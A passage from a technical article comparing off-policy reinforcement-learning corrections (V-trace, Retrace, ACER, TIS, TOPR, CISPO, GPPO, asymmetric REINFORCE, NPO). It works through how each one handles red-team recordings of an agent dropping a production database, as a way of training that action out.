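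These divergences weight each action by its probability under the current policy, so the drop has almost no effect on them. They depend mainly on whether the data covers the agent's usual actions. The mask from Li, Liu and colleagues uses the divergence in the other direction, $\text{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi)$, where the drop has a large effect.

Schmitt and colleagues avoided a test based on a small ratio for the recorded action. Such a test would discard the drops and keep the safe actions from the same source, which would introduce another bias. Their test removes a rejected step from both the policy update and the critic's update. In the three-step recording, an inserted drop command would remove $s_0$, but the critic could still learn from $s_1$ and $s_2$ if those steps passed the test.

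### Retrace and ACER

A critic can also learn the value of the drop itself. Retrace, which Munos, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Safe and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, estimates $Q(s,a)$, the value of taking a particular action in a state. Its target is

$$Q(s_0, a_0) + \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\,(c_1 c_2 \cdots c_t)\,\Big(R_t + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[Q(s_{t+1}, a)\big] - Q(s_t, a_t)\Big)$$

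with $c_t = \lambda \min(1, r_t)$, where $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The product starts at $c_1$, so the ratio for the first action never appears. As *rl-triton* (2026) explains, Retrace evaluates a given state and action, so the off-policy correction begins only with the next action.

In the three-step recording with $\lambda = 1$, the target for the drop is $0 + 0 + 0 + 1 \times 1 \times (-1) = -1$ on the first pass. The drop's probability of one in a million does not affect the target. A Retrace critic stores this value for the drop directly, whereas with a V-trace critic it can only be inferred from the estimate for the next state.

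Retrace also avoids V-trace's bias. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Off-Policy TD-Learning via Generalized Bellman Operators* (2021) writes Retrace with two separate weights, like V-trace, and shows that it caps only the trace weight $c$. For a table of values, Munos and colleagues prove that Retrace's estimates converge to the current policy's values for any behaviour policy. An older method, tree-backup, has the same guarantee but uses $c_t = \lambda\,\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$. With $\lambda = 1$, ten actions that each have probability 0.7 under both policies would reduce the product of these weights to 0.03, even though no correction is needed. Retrace would keep the product at 1.

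Using $Q$ requires a critic that scores every possible action. Espeholt and colleagues built V-trace on $V$ because many actor-critic methods do not learn $Q$.

ACER combines Retrace with a policy update that corrects for the cap. Wang, Bapst and colleagues (2016), in *Sample Efficient Actor-Critic with Experience Replay*, split the update into a capped term for the recorded action and a second term averaged over the current policy's own actions:

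$$\min(r, c)\,\big(Q^{\text{ret}} - V\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s) \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{b \sim \pi}\Big[\max\Big(0,\, 1 - \frac{c}{r(b)}\Big)\big(Q(s,b) - V\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(b \mid s)\Big]$$

Here $c$ is a fixed cap, $Q^{\text{ret}}$ is the Retrace target and $r(b)$ is the ratio for action $b$. The second term restores what the cap removed, using the critic's estimate instead of recorded outcomes.

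With a cap of 10 and the old logs, the first term contributes an average of $0.000001 \times 10 \times (-1) = -0.00001$. The second contributes $0.1 \times 0.9999 \times (-1) = -0.09999$. They add up to the correct −0.1, provided that the critic estimates the value of the drop accurately.

In the red team's recordings, the drop's ratio is far below the cap, so the second term is zero. Setting $c = 0$ would make the update depend entirely on the critic, but it would average over the policy's own actions and so multiply the drop's advantage by 0.000001.

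| Method | Average contribution of the drop, red-team data | Average contribution of the drop, old logs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | −0.000001 | −0.1 |
| V-trace, ρ̄ = 1 | −0.000001 | −0.000001 |
| V-trace with one eighth on-policy data | −0.000001 | −0.0125 |
| ACER, c = 10 | −0.000001 | −0.1 |

All of these methods are designed to follow the gradient of expected reward, and for red-team data they all do. A developer who wants a larger update has to use the critic's estimate differently. For instance, the natural policy gradient changes each logit in proportion to the advantage, and a Retrace critic trained on recorded drops could supply the missing advantage of −1.

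### Capped weights in language-model training

Language-model developers took up capped weights in 2025 for a different problem, the mismatch between the inference engine's probabilities and the training software's. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) pointed out that this makes supposedly on-policy training off-policy. Their correction, truncated importance sampling (TIS), multiplies each token's gradient by

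$$\min\Big(\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{infer}}(a \mid s)},\; C\Big)$$

Truncated importance sampling (TIS) uses V-trace's capped weight for the policy update, without the critic. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* reports that TIS stabilises training even when the inference engine runs at much lower numerical precision, but *Beyond Precision* (2026) found that truncation and masking sometimes only delay a collapse.

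IcePop, a related method, sets the weight to zero when the ratio falls outside a band. TIS and IcePop are both options in verl, a library for training language models with reinforcement learning. *Rollout Correction* (Li, 2025) gives a default cap of 2 for TIS and an example band of 0.5 to 5 for IcePop. The guide also recommends these corrections for replayed data and expert demonstrations, so a developer might well use them for red-team recordings.

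TIS would leave the recorded drop with its weight of 0.000002, and IcePop would reduce it to zero. The library's lower limit on the ratio, about 0.000000002, exists only to prevent numerical errors. With the PPO loss, one of verl's modes puts the inference engine's probability in the denominator of the ratio, and clipping then removes the drop's gradient completely. Another set of verl instructions, nano-verl's *Rollout Importance Sampling*, describes a default veto that discards a whole response if any token has a ratio below 0.0001, so a single recorded drop would be enough to discard the response.

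*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods on three mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token. Small numerical differences can change which parts a model uses, so the mismatch between training and inference is especially large in these models. Yu and colleagues trained the models on grade-school mathematics and averaged their accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks.

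| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 30.99% | 35.83% | 68.26% |
| Exact ratio | 32.48% | 35.47% | 68.72% |
| TIS | 31.40% | 36.02% | 69.14% |
| IcePop | 34.18% | 36.73% | 68.99% |
| CIS | 34.78% | 37.16% | 69.88% |

CIS is their own method. It starts from the observation that the same disagreement between the engines changes the ratio by different amounts, depending on how confident the model is. If $p$ is the training software's probability for the token and $\varepsilon$ is the difference in log-odds between the two engines, the ratio is

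$$p + (1 - p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

With $e^{\varepsilon} = 2$, the ratio is 1.9 for a token with $p = 0.1$ but 1.01 for one with $p = 0.99$. A fixed cap therefore mostly affects low-probability tokens. CIS instead uses a cap of $1 + 2.3(1 - p)$, which is tighter for high-probability tokens. Most differences between the methods are small, and TIS's result on the first model varied by 2.5 points between training runs.

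Espeholt and colleagues got their best results on video games with a cap of 1, but when Yu and colleagues trained the Qwen1.5 model with a fixed cap of 1, its average accuracy fell from 28.93% before training to 8.75%.

CIS sets no lower limit on the weight because raising small ratios would add bias without making the gradient noticeably less noisy. On the tokens that Yu and colleagues measured, ratios above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the variance. When they added a floor of $(1 + p)/2$, the Qwen1.5 model's average accuracy fell from 34.78% to 6.01%.

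That floor would have given the recorded drop a weight of 0.5, 250,000 times its ordinary importance weight. But the floor applied to every token in the batch, whether the advantage was positive or negative, so the collapse is much weaker evidence against a floor applied only to a few recorded catastrophes.

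## Removing the weight or holding it above zero

Without an importance weight, each recorded example of the agent dropping the database lowers that action's logit by almost 1 at a learning rate of 1, whether the agent takes the action once in a hundred decisions or once in a billion. Setting a minimum weight has the same effect, but with smaller updates. Both changes restore the missing signal, but the updates keep lowering the logit however rare the action becomes, and they also change how often the agent takes the safe actions.

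### The push without a weight

For a recorded action $a$ with weight $w$ and advantage $A$, the gradient with respect to the logit of any action $b$ is

$$w\,A\,\big(\mathbf{1}[b = a] - \pi(b \mid s)\big)$$

For a recorded drop with $w = 1$ and $A = -1$, the gradient on the drop's own logit is $-(1 - \pi)$.

| Probability of the drop | Push with the importance weight | Push without it |
|---|---|---|
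| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.01 | −0.02 | −0.99 |
| 0.000001 | −0.000002 | −0.999999 |
| 0.000000001 | −0.000000002 | −0.999999999 |

Unweighted training on the drop maximises $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$, which has no upper limit. It is 13.8 at a probability of one in a million, 20.7 at one in a billion and 230 at $10^{-100}$. But expected reward can rise by at most 0.000001 from its starting value.

On-policy REINFORCE doesn't use a weight either, but it avoids this problem because the model rarely generates responses that have a small probability (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025, *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*). In off-policy training, a recorded negative example appears as often as the developer replays it, however small its probability is.

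Positive examples offset negative ones less as the good action becomes more likely. A recorded backup with an advantage of +1 raises its own logit by 0.3 when the agent already backs up 70% of the time, but by only 0.03 at 97%. *ASymPO* (2026) describes this kind of imbalance in training that ignores the behaviour policy. Advantages within a group add up to zero, but each one multiplies a log-probability, so positive and negative examples can contribute very different amounts to the loss. The log-probabilities are −13.8 for the drop and −0.36 for the backup. The gradients on the two logits differ less, at 1 and 0.3, but the negative example still has the larger effect.

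### The squeezing effect

The same gradient raises the logit of every other action by that action's probability, so most of the total increase goes to backing up. The table shows the effect of repeated steps with a learning rate of 1.

| Action | Start | After 1 recorded drop | After 4 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back up, then migrate | 70% | 79.1% | 97.4% | 99.99% |
| Ask the user | 25% | 18.0% | 2.3% | 0.006% |
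| Run a read-only check | 5% | 2.9% | 0.28% | 0.0008% |
| Drop the production database | 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Four recorded drops bring the drop's probability below one in a billion. By then, the share of decisions in which the agent asks the user has fallen from 25% to 2.3%, although no example penalised asking.

The drop had only a millionth of the probability. If training lowered its logit and left the others unchanged, the probability it lost would go to the safe actions in proportion to their current probabilities, so their relative probabilities would stay the same. (The natural policy gradient does this here, because the safe actions all have the same advantage.) The ordinary gradient also raises the safe actions' logits by unequal amounts, so the most likely safe action takes probability from the others. Training with a smaller learning rate takes more steps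 but changes the probabilities in much the same way.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect. It proves that the most likely of the other outputs always gains probability, and that the effect is stronger when the penalised output is less likely. The running example shows the same trend. If the agent initially drops the database half the time, and the safe actions share the rest in their usual proportions, one step makes all three safe actions more likely. Asking the user rises from 12.5% to 14.6%. Every alternative can gain here because penalising a common mistake frees up enough probability for all of them, whereas penalising a rare one mostly moves probability from some alternatives to others.

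*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces the effect in a plain softmax classifier, so the effect requires neither a large network nor language. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Penalising an unlikely rejected response can also lower the probability of the preferred response if some third response is more likely than both. The paper reduces the learning rate when the rejected response is already unlikely. This restores stable updates, but for a recorded drop it would also remove much of the push that the developer wanted. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from single tokens to whole responses.

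The harm depends on which action is most likely. In the running example, the agent is most likely to back up, so its behavior becomes less varied but stays safe. In another state, the most likely action might be migrating without a backup, and repeated training on the recorded drop would then make the agent do that more often.

### Lower and upper limits on the weight

Le Roux and colleagues' method, TOPR, belongs to a family in which the weight has a lower limit $a$ and an upper limit $b$:

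$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu}\big[\min(\max(r, a),\, b)\; R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(\tau)\big]$$

Here $\tau$ is a whole response, $R(\tau)$ is its reward and $r$ is its importance ratio. The limits are $a^+$ and $b^+$ for good examples, and $a^-$ and $b^-$ for bad ones. Several familiar methods differ only in these four numbers.

| Method | Limits for good examples | Limits for bad examples | Objective bounded? | Weight × reward for the recorded drop |
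|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised finetuning on good examples | 1 to 1 | 0 to 0 | Yes | 0 |
| REINFORCE without a weight | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | No | −1 |
| REINFORCE with the exact ratio | 0 to ∞ | 0 to ∞ | Yes | −0.000002 |
| Truncated importance sampling | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | Yes | −0.000002 |
| TOPR | 1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | Yes | −0.000002 |

TOPR gives good responses their full weight, so the model can learn quickly from a good response it would rarely write. For bad responses it uses the truncated ratio, so the push against them fades as they become unlikely.

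Le Roux and colleagues state that any floor above zero for bad examples makes the objective unbounded. The reason is visible in the function that has the required gradient. When $r$ is below the floor $a$, the weight stays at $a$, and the matching objective for one example is

$$a\,\Big(1 + \log \frac{r}{a}\Big)\, R(\tau)$$

As $r$ approaches zero, the logarithm goes to minus infinity, and multiplying it by a negative reward gives plus infinity. Setting $a = 0$ removes the logarithmic region near zero, so a bad example with a reward of −1 contributes $-r$ while $r$ is below the cap, which is at most zero. Good examples can't push the total to plus infinity either, because $\pi(\tau)$ is at most 1.

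Suppose a developer sets a floor of 0.01 on the weight of the recorded drop. With $\mu = 0.5$, the drop contributes 0.038 to the objective when its probability is one in a million and 0.072 when it is one in a billion. Each further thousandfold reduction in probability adds 0.035, even though the best possible expected reward is zero.

A lower floor slows the push without changing its direction. With a floor of 0.01, the drop's probability reaches one in a billion after nearly 400 recorded drops instead of four. If the training data contains nothing else, the agent then backs up about 98% of the time and asks the user about 2% of the time, so the squeezing is no milder. But the lower floor gives other training data more opportunity to restore the balance.

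The unbounded objective gives training no natural stopping point, but that alone doesn't establish Le Roux and colleagues' conclusion that any positive floor must eventually ruin the model. A developer could remove the drop from the data once its probability was low enough. Experiments would have to measure how much damage the model suffers before then.

### TOPR's experiments

Le Roux and colleagues tested these methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They used Llama 3 8B to generate 16 solutions to each of 7,473 training problems, then trained the same model in one pass over these roughly 120,000 solutions, without collecting new ones. The reward was +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one, with no baseline.

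REINFORCE without a weight improved accuracy at first and then collapsed. By the end, the model's outputs were overwhelmingly degenerate and lacked the phrase that should introduce the answer. PPO made little progress because most examples soon fell outside its clipping bounds. DPO did better, and TOPR did best. Training only on correct solutions was stable but much less accurate than TOPR.

A separate experiment tested the upper limit on the weights. In the initial setup, importance sampling without a cap performed as well as TOPR, although its gradients grew steadily larger as the model moved away from the data. This setup concealed the problem because only about a third of the examples were negative and gradient clipping limited the length of each update to 1. When the researchers raised the share of negatives to 60% and the clipping limit to 100, the model trained without a cap on the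 weights finished with 31% bad reasonings, compared with 12% for the base model. TOPR still improved on the base model. This result supports capping large weights, although TOPR also differed by giving unlikely good examples their full weight. The experiment did not test the effect of small weights on bad examples, because these were the same in both methods.

Negative examples helped TOPR a great deal. With rewards of ±1, a baseline $c$ gives each good example a weight of $1 - c$ and each bad one $1 + c$. If a fraction $p$ of the examples are good, their effective share is

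$$\tilde{p} = \frac{p(1 - c)}{1 + (1 - 2p)c}$$

TOPR was most accurate when the effective share of good examples was about 10–20%, and accuracy fell markedly above 50%. Datasets with 10% and 50% good examples gave similar curves when the baseline made their effective shares equal.

The model itself often made the mistakes used in these experiments. For example, when Le Roux and colleagues trained an 8B model to check solutions, 34.2% of its judgements were unreadable before training and 0.9% afterwards. They left data from a different source to future work, noting that it seemed to pose numerical challenges. TOPR's stability comes from letting small ratios shrink toward zero, so it gives the recorded drop no more signal than truncated importance sampling does.

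### CISPO and DISPO

CISPO, which the company MiniMax introduced in 2025 with its M1 model, keeps the importance weight between two limits and multiplies every token's gradient by it:

$$\min\big(\max(r_t,\, 1 - \varepsilon_{\text{low}}),\; 1 + \varepsilon_{\text{high}}\big)\, A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

CISPO's effect on the recorded drop depends on $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$. A value of 0.2 keeps the weight at or above 0.8, while a value of 1 sets no floor and leaves the drop's weight at 0.000002. Karaman, Rawal and colleagues (2026) note in *DISPO* that MiniMax never released the values it used. In their runs, CISPO was stable with $\varepsilon_{\text{low}} = 1$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{high}} = 100$, which put almost no limit on the weight, and it collapsed when they reduced either value.

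Their method, DISPO, sets the limits separately for correct and incorrect responses. To find out which limits matter, they trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics and switched off parts of the weighting one at a time.

Karaman and colleagues held the weight at 1 or more for tokens in incorrect responses that training had already made less likely. With this floor, training kept lowering the tokens' probability at full strength. Accuracy fell quickly and response length shrank towards zero, which they describe as the model learning to give up on answering.

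They say the collapse happens because the gradient of $\log \pi$ grows as the probability approaches zero. With respect to the token's own logit, however, the gradient's size is $1 - \pi$, which never exceeds 1. It rises only from 0.5 when $\pi = 0.5$ to about 1 for a rare token. The importance weight would normally shrink the update for rare tokens. With a floor of 1 on the weight, the update stays near full size for these tokens, where the squeezing effect is also strongest.

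The opposite restriction, capping the weight at 1 for bad tokens that had become more likely, also failed. The model began repeating itself and its responses suddenly grew longer. Yu and colleagues also reported a collapse with a fixed cap of 1, although their cap applied to good tokens as well. Liu and Chen, however, got better results by completely removing the gradient from bad tokens with high ratios. It is unclear why the findings disagree.

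The final version of DISPO has no floor for bad tokens and a very high cap. It scored 61.04% on the 2024 AIME competition, compared with 55.42% for CISPO and 50.21% for DAPO, a version of GRPO with a higher upper clipping bound. The researchers chose each method's checkpoint by its score on the same test, so all three scores are probably somewhat too high.

### GPPO: a floor that seemed to work

Su, Pan and colleagues (2025), by contrast, argue in *Klear-Reasoner* that bad tokens should keep a gradient after they become unlikely. PPO removes it once the ratio falls below $1 - \varepsilon$, and they argue that the model must then sample similar mistakes repeatedly before it corrects them. Their method, GPPO, uses the weight $1 - \varepsilon$ there instead of zero. It multiplies the bound by $r/\text{sg}(r)$, where $\text{sg}$ tells the software to treat its argument as a constant. This factor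 always equals 1, so the objective's value is unchanged, but its gradient is no longer zero.

With the usual $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the recorded drop would get a weight of 0.8, which is 400,000 times its importance ratio.

| Method | Weight on good tokens | Weight on bad tokens | Weight × advantage for the recorded drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISPO, ε = 0.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 | −0.8 |
| CISPO in Karaman and colleagues' runs | 0 to 101 | 0 to 101 | −0.000002 |
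| DISPO | 0.8 to 11 | 0 to 101 | −0.000002 |
| GPPO | 0 to 1.28 | 0.8 to ∞ | −0.8 |

Su and colleagues compared GPPO with CISPO and with GRPO using a raised upper clipping bound, and published the results only as curves. GPPO scored higher than both on AIME 2024 and on a programming benchmark. Most gradient norms stayed between 0.05 and 0.08 for all three methods. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the floor because GPPO also restores gradients for good tokens with high ratios.

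The follow-up *CE-GPPO* (2025) has more informative experiments. It multiplies the weight on clipped bad tokens by $\beta_1$ and the weight on clipped good tokens by $\beta_2$. With $\beta_1 = 0.5$, a clipped bad token has a weight of $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. The table gives accuracy on AIME for two models, with $\beta_2 = 1$ in both versions of CE-GPPO.

| Method | Weight on clipped bad tokens | 1.5B, 2024 | 1.5B, 2025 | 7B, 2024 | 7B, 2025 |
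|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 33.4% | 28.1% | 55.3% | 40.3% |
| DAPO | 0 | 40.0% | 28.4% | 59.7% | 48.7% |
| CE-GPPO, β₁ = 0.5 | 0.4 | 42.0% | 33.9% | 62.3% | 49.1% |
| CE-GPPO, β₁ = 0.75 | 0.6 | 43.6% | 31.0% | 66.0% | 51.4% |

With $\beta_1 = 0$ and $\beta_2 = 1$, the 7B model's outputs became more varied early in training, but its accuracy showed no clear gain. That model's best run used $\beta_1 = 0.75$, so some downward push on unlikely bad tokens seems to have helped. Too strong a push hurt the smaller model, whose entropy fell quickly and whose performance then deteriorated with $\beta_1 = 1$ and $\beta_2 = 0.5$. The paper attributes this to the push on unlikely bad tokens raising the probability of the most likely tokens, which is the squeezing effect.

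### Data age, reuse and the share of negatives

The experiments with floors gave mixed results.

| Experiment | Floor on unlikely bad examples | Training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le Roux and colleagues, REINFORCE | 1 | One fixed set of solutions | Improved, then collapsed |
| Karaman and colleagues, ablation | 1 | New batches, 16 updates on each | Collapsed |
| Su and colleagues, GPPO | 0.8 | New batches, 8 updates on each | Stable |
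| *CE-GPPO*, β₂ = 1 | 0.4 or 0.6 | New batches | Stable for up to 1,000 steps |
| *CE-GPPO*, β₁ = 1, β₂ = 0.5 | 0.8 | New batches | Deteriorated |

The effect of a floor on the weight depends a good deal on the age of the data. The average push on an action is roughly its frequency in the data multiplied by its weight. In new batches, the frequency is close to the action's current probability. With a floor of 0.8, an action that the agent takes once in a million decisions gets an average push of about −0.0000008 per decision, and this shrinks as the action becomes rarer. The frequency in new data therefore supplies the factor of $\pi$ that the floor removed from the weight. In the red team's recordings, the drop's frequency stays at 0.5, so the same floor gives an average push of −0.4. This is 500,000 times larger and does not shrink as the agent becomes less likely to choose the drop.

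GPPO can therefore be stable even though its objective is unbounded for fixed data. Its success is weak evidence of what the same floor would do with a recorded drop. Le Roux and colleagues' REINFORCE run, in which the data never changed, is the closest of these experiments to that case.

The age of the samples doesn't explain the difference between GPPO and Karaman and colleagues' ablation as easily, since both used new batches. But Karaman and colleagues made twice as many updates on each batch, which gives a token's probability more time to fall before its ratio returns to 1. Their floor was also 25% higher. Su and colleagues started with a model already finetuned on worked solutions, while Karaman and colleagues started with a base model. The main Klear-Reasoner run also included a supervised loss on correct responses, which would counteract squeezing.

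The share of negatives clearly matters when rewards are a raw +1 and −1, as in Le Roux and colleagues' experiments. It explains less in GRPO-style methods, where the advantages in each group add up to zero however many responses are wrong. But long wrong answers can still contribute more tokens, and a floor on the weight of bad tokens can upset the balance as their ratios fall. In *CE-GPPO*, the run that deteriorated gave a high weight to clipped bad tokens and a low weight to clipped good tokens.

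None of these papers varied the floor, the number of updates and the share of negatives separately on one model. Yu and colleagues' model collapsed with a floor of $(1 + p)/2$, which is between 0.5 and 1, even though it was learning from its own rollouts. Using new data may therefore not be enough to prevent collapse.

### How the baseline decides between improvement and collapse

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, leave out the importance weight and control the push with the baseline $V$ instead. Their update is

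$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[(r(y) - V)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y)\big]$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward for response $y$. In on-policy training the baseline doesn't change the average update. With off-policy data, it changes the policy that training ends up with.

Let $V^\mu$ be the behaviour policy's average reward. For a table of softmax logits, Arnal and colleagues prove that if $V < V^\mu$, training converges to

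$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\max\big(0,\; \mu(y)(r(y) - V) - c\big)}{V^\mu - V}$$

where the constant $c$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This policy earns at least as much as the behaviour policy. When $V$ reaches $V^\mu$, the result changes abruptly and the policy typically keeps only one response.

We can apply the theorem to the running example. The red team again drops the database half the time and otherwise acts like the agent, so $V^\mu = -0.5$.

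| Baseline V | Initial push on the drop per decision | Back up | Ask | Check | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | +0.25 | 52.5% | 18.8% | 3.8% | 25% |
| −1 | −0.0000005 | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0 |
| −0.9 | −0.05 | 74.6% | 24.0% | 1.5% | 0 |
| −0.75 | −0.125 | 83.8% | 16.3% | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −0.25 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.5 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last four columns show the policy that training converges to from the agent's usual starting point. A baseline of 0 gives the unweighted push from the start of this section, and squeezing leaves only the most likely action. With a baseline of −1, the drop contributes nothing and training only imitates the safe actions. A baseline of −0.9 is a useful compromise because it lowers the drop's probability from one in a million to one in a billion after about 100 recorded decisions, and the agent keeps all three safe actions.

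With a baseline of −1.5, the agent learns a policy that drops the database a quarter of the time. This still satisfies the theorem, which compares the learned policy with the behaviour policy. Here the behaviour policy is a red team that drops the database half the time, so the guarantee sets a very low standard.

The data must also contain safe actions in the same state. If an engineer inserts the drop command into every recording, $V^\mu$ is −1, and no baseline below −1 lowers the probability of the drop command.

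Arnal and colleagues advise lowering the baseline as the data becomes more off-policy, although a very low baseline slows learning. They report that experiments on simple choice problems and with Llama 8B and Qwen 3B models supported a conservative baseline. Lei and colleagues tried the method on old rollouts and got an average accuracy of 48.4%, compared with 46.4% for GRPO. The method scored higher than GRPO on four mathematics benchmarks and lower on three, including both years of AIME.

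This advice seems to conflict with TOPR's best results, which came from data with an effective share of 80–90% negatives. The difference is that TOPR's weight lets the effect of each negative example fade, whereas asymmetric REINFORCE keeps pushing the example's probability down and needs enough positive examples to keep the rest of the policy stable.

The theorem may also explain why REINFORCE collapsed on GSM8K when about two thirds of the solutions were correct. The average reward over the whole dataset was above the baseline of 0, but each problem has its own average. On a problem with four correct solutions out of 16, for example, the average is −0.5, so a baseline of 0 is too high.

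Even at −0.9, the objective remains unbounded and the drop's logit keeps falling relative to the others. This does no harm in a table of logits, because the safe examples determine the relative probabilities of the other actions. The theorem doesn't cover language models, where the logits share parameters.

*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) shows why a low baseline can teach a model to drop a database. Lowering the baseline by $\delta$ is the same as adding $\delta$ times a supervised loss that imitates the behaviour policy. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) gives the same interpretation for data from an older version of the model. It is usually harmless for a model to imitate an older version of itself, but imitating a red team means copying its database drops. The guarantee in Cao et al. uses a small shift that shrinks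 as the data grows and is about 0.005 for 10,000 prompts with 16 responses each.

They also ask when an optimal policy stays put under an update of this kind. Without exact importance weights for the whole response, it generally does so only if the objective includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, together with a suitable baseline. The penalty replaces each reward with

$$R - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

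and the push stops when this quantity is the same for every action. If the reference is the agent's starting policy, the drop's final probability is about $10^{-6} \times e^{-1/\beta}$, or $4.5 \times 10^{-11}$ for $\beta = 0.1$. The safe actions return to their original proportions, so the squeezing is only temporary. For tasks with several steps, the proof assumes that each action has a predictable result. That holds when a model is only writing text, but often fails when an agent runs commands on a live system.

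## Losses that keep a bounded push on unlikely actions

A floor on the importance weight keeps lowering the drop's logit indefinitely, whereas a KL penalty towards the starting policy stops the push once the drop reaches a specific probability. Other losses also limit the push, but some of them leave almost none for an action with a probability of one in a million.

Each loss in this section multiplies the gradient of $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ by a weight, and a negative weight makes the action less likely. The push on the drop's logit is the weight times $1 - \pi$, which is almost equal to the weight because $\pi$ is close to zero for the drop. All the numbers for the recorded drop are derived from the formulas. The experiments on these losses involved mathematics, programming, text generation and unlearning, not agents that destroy data.

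### Losses that fade in proportion to the probability

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, introduced the unlikelihood loss to stop language models from repeating themselves:

$$-\log\big(1 - \pi(a \mid s)\big)$$

Minimising this loss gives a weight of $-\pi/(1 - \pi)$, so the push on the action's logit is exactly $-\pi$. For the drop this is −0.000001, almost equal to the exact gradient of expected reward. The push has no end point because it shrinks as the probability falls.

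The loss suits its original purpose because repeated tokens are usually ones the model already favours. The Transformer that Welleck and colleagues trained repeated a token from the preceding 128 words in 62% of its predictions, compared with 49% of tokens in human text.

*Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) derives the same push but warns that the loss can be unstable. The gradients on the logits are bounded, however. The gradient on any other token $j$ is its probability $p_j$ times $\pi/(1-\pi)$. This factor grows without limit as $\pi$ approaches 1, but $p_j$ can't exceed $1 - \pi$, so the product never exceeds $\pi$.

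*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) limits the gradient on negative examples to that of binary cross-entropy to stabilise reinforcement learning for a recommendation model. For a negative example, binary cross-entropy is the unlikelihood loss, so the drop could get a push of at most 0.000001.

*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* enlarges small signals with a shaping function. Its method, LUFFY, trains a model on a stronger model's solutions. In practice it sets the stronger model's probability to 1, removes the clip for these solutions, and replaces the ratio with

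$$f(\pi) = \frac{\pi}{\pi + \gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 0.1$$

Differentiating $f$ gives a weight of

$$\frac{\gamma\,\pi}{(\pi + \gamma)^2}\,A$$

For the recorded drop, this is −0.00001. Without shaping it would be −0.000001, so shaping makes the push ten times larger but still negligible.

LUFFY applies the function only to correct solutions, where it works much better than on incorrect ones. As an unfamiliar good token becomes more likely, its weight grows until $\pi = 0.1$. A bad token becomes less likely instead, so each successful update makes the next one smaller. Without the function, the model mainly reinforced tokens it already found likely, and its outputs quickly became less varied. LUFFY scored an average of 6.4 points higher than earlier methods on six mathematics benchmarks, but that result is not evidence about negative examples.

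A much smaller $\gamma$ would help. The weight peaks at a quarter of the advantage when $\pi = \gamma$, so setting $\gamma$ to 0.000001 gives the drop a push of −0.25. The push shrinks to −0.001 at a probability of one in a billion. No experiment tests a $\gamma$ this low. *Reuse your FLOPs* compared 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2 when it reproduced LUFFY, and chose 0.1.

*Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) weights each response by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, again so that the penalty on unlikely wrong answers fades. If the drop is a single action, its weight is −0.000001. If it is one token in a response of 200 and the other tokens are nearly certain, the weight is −0.93 before division by length. In a response that long, how much the penalty fades depends almost entirely on the probabilities of the harmless tokens.

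### Negative preference optimization

Unlearning means removing the influence of particular data, such as private or copyrighted text, from a trained model. The simplest method, gradient ascent, lowers the log-probability of that text with a constant weight of −1. This is the same update as unweighted training on recorded drops.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that gradient ascent quickly ruined the model. Their alternative, NPO, is DPO without the preferred response. The loss is

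$$\frac{2}{\beta} \log\Big(1 + \Big(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}\Big)^{\beta}\Big)$$

and minimising it gives a weight of

$$-\frac{2\,\pi^{\beta}}{\pi^{\beta} + \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before unlearning, so the weight starts at −1. The weight moves toward zero as the unwanted text becomes less likely, and $\beta$ determines how fast. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

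NPO keeps a substantial push on the drop even when the red team's policy is the reference. The small exponent $\beta = 0.1$ raises the importance ratio from 0.000002 to $0.000002^{0.1} = 0.27$, so the weight is $-2 \times 0.27 / 1.27 = -0.42$.

| Reference policy | β | Push at 10⁻⁶ | Push at 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red team | 0.1 | −0.42 | −0.24 |
| Red team | 1 | −0.000004 | −0.000000004 |
| Agent's starting policy | 0.1 | −1 | −0.67 |
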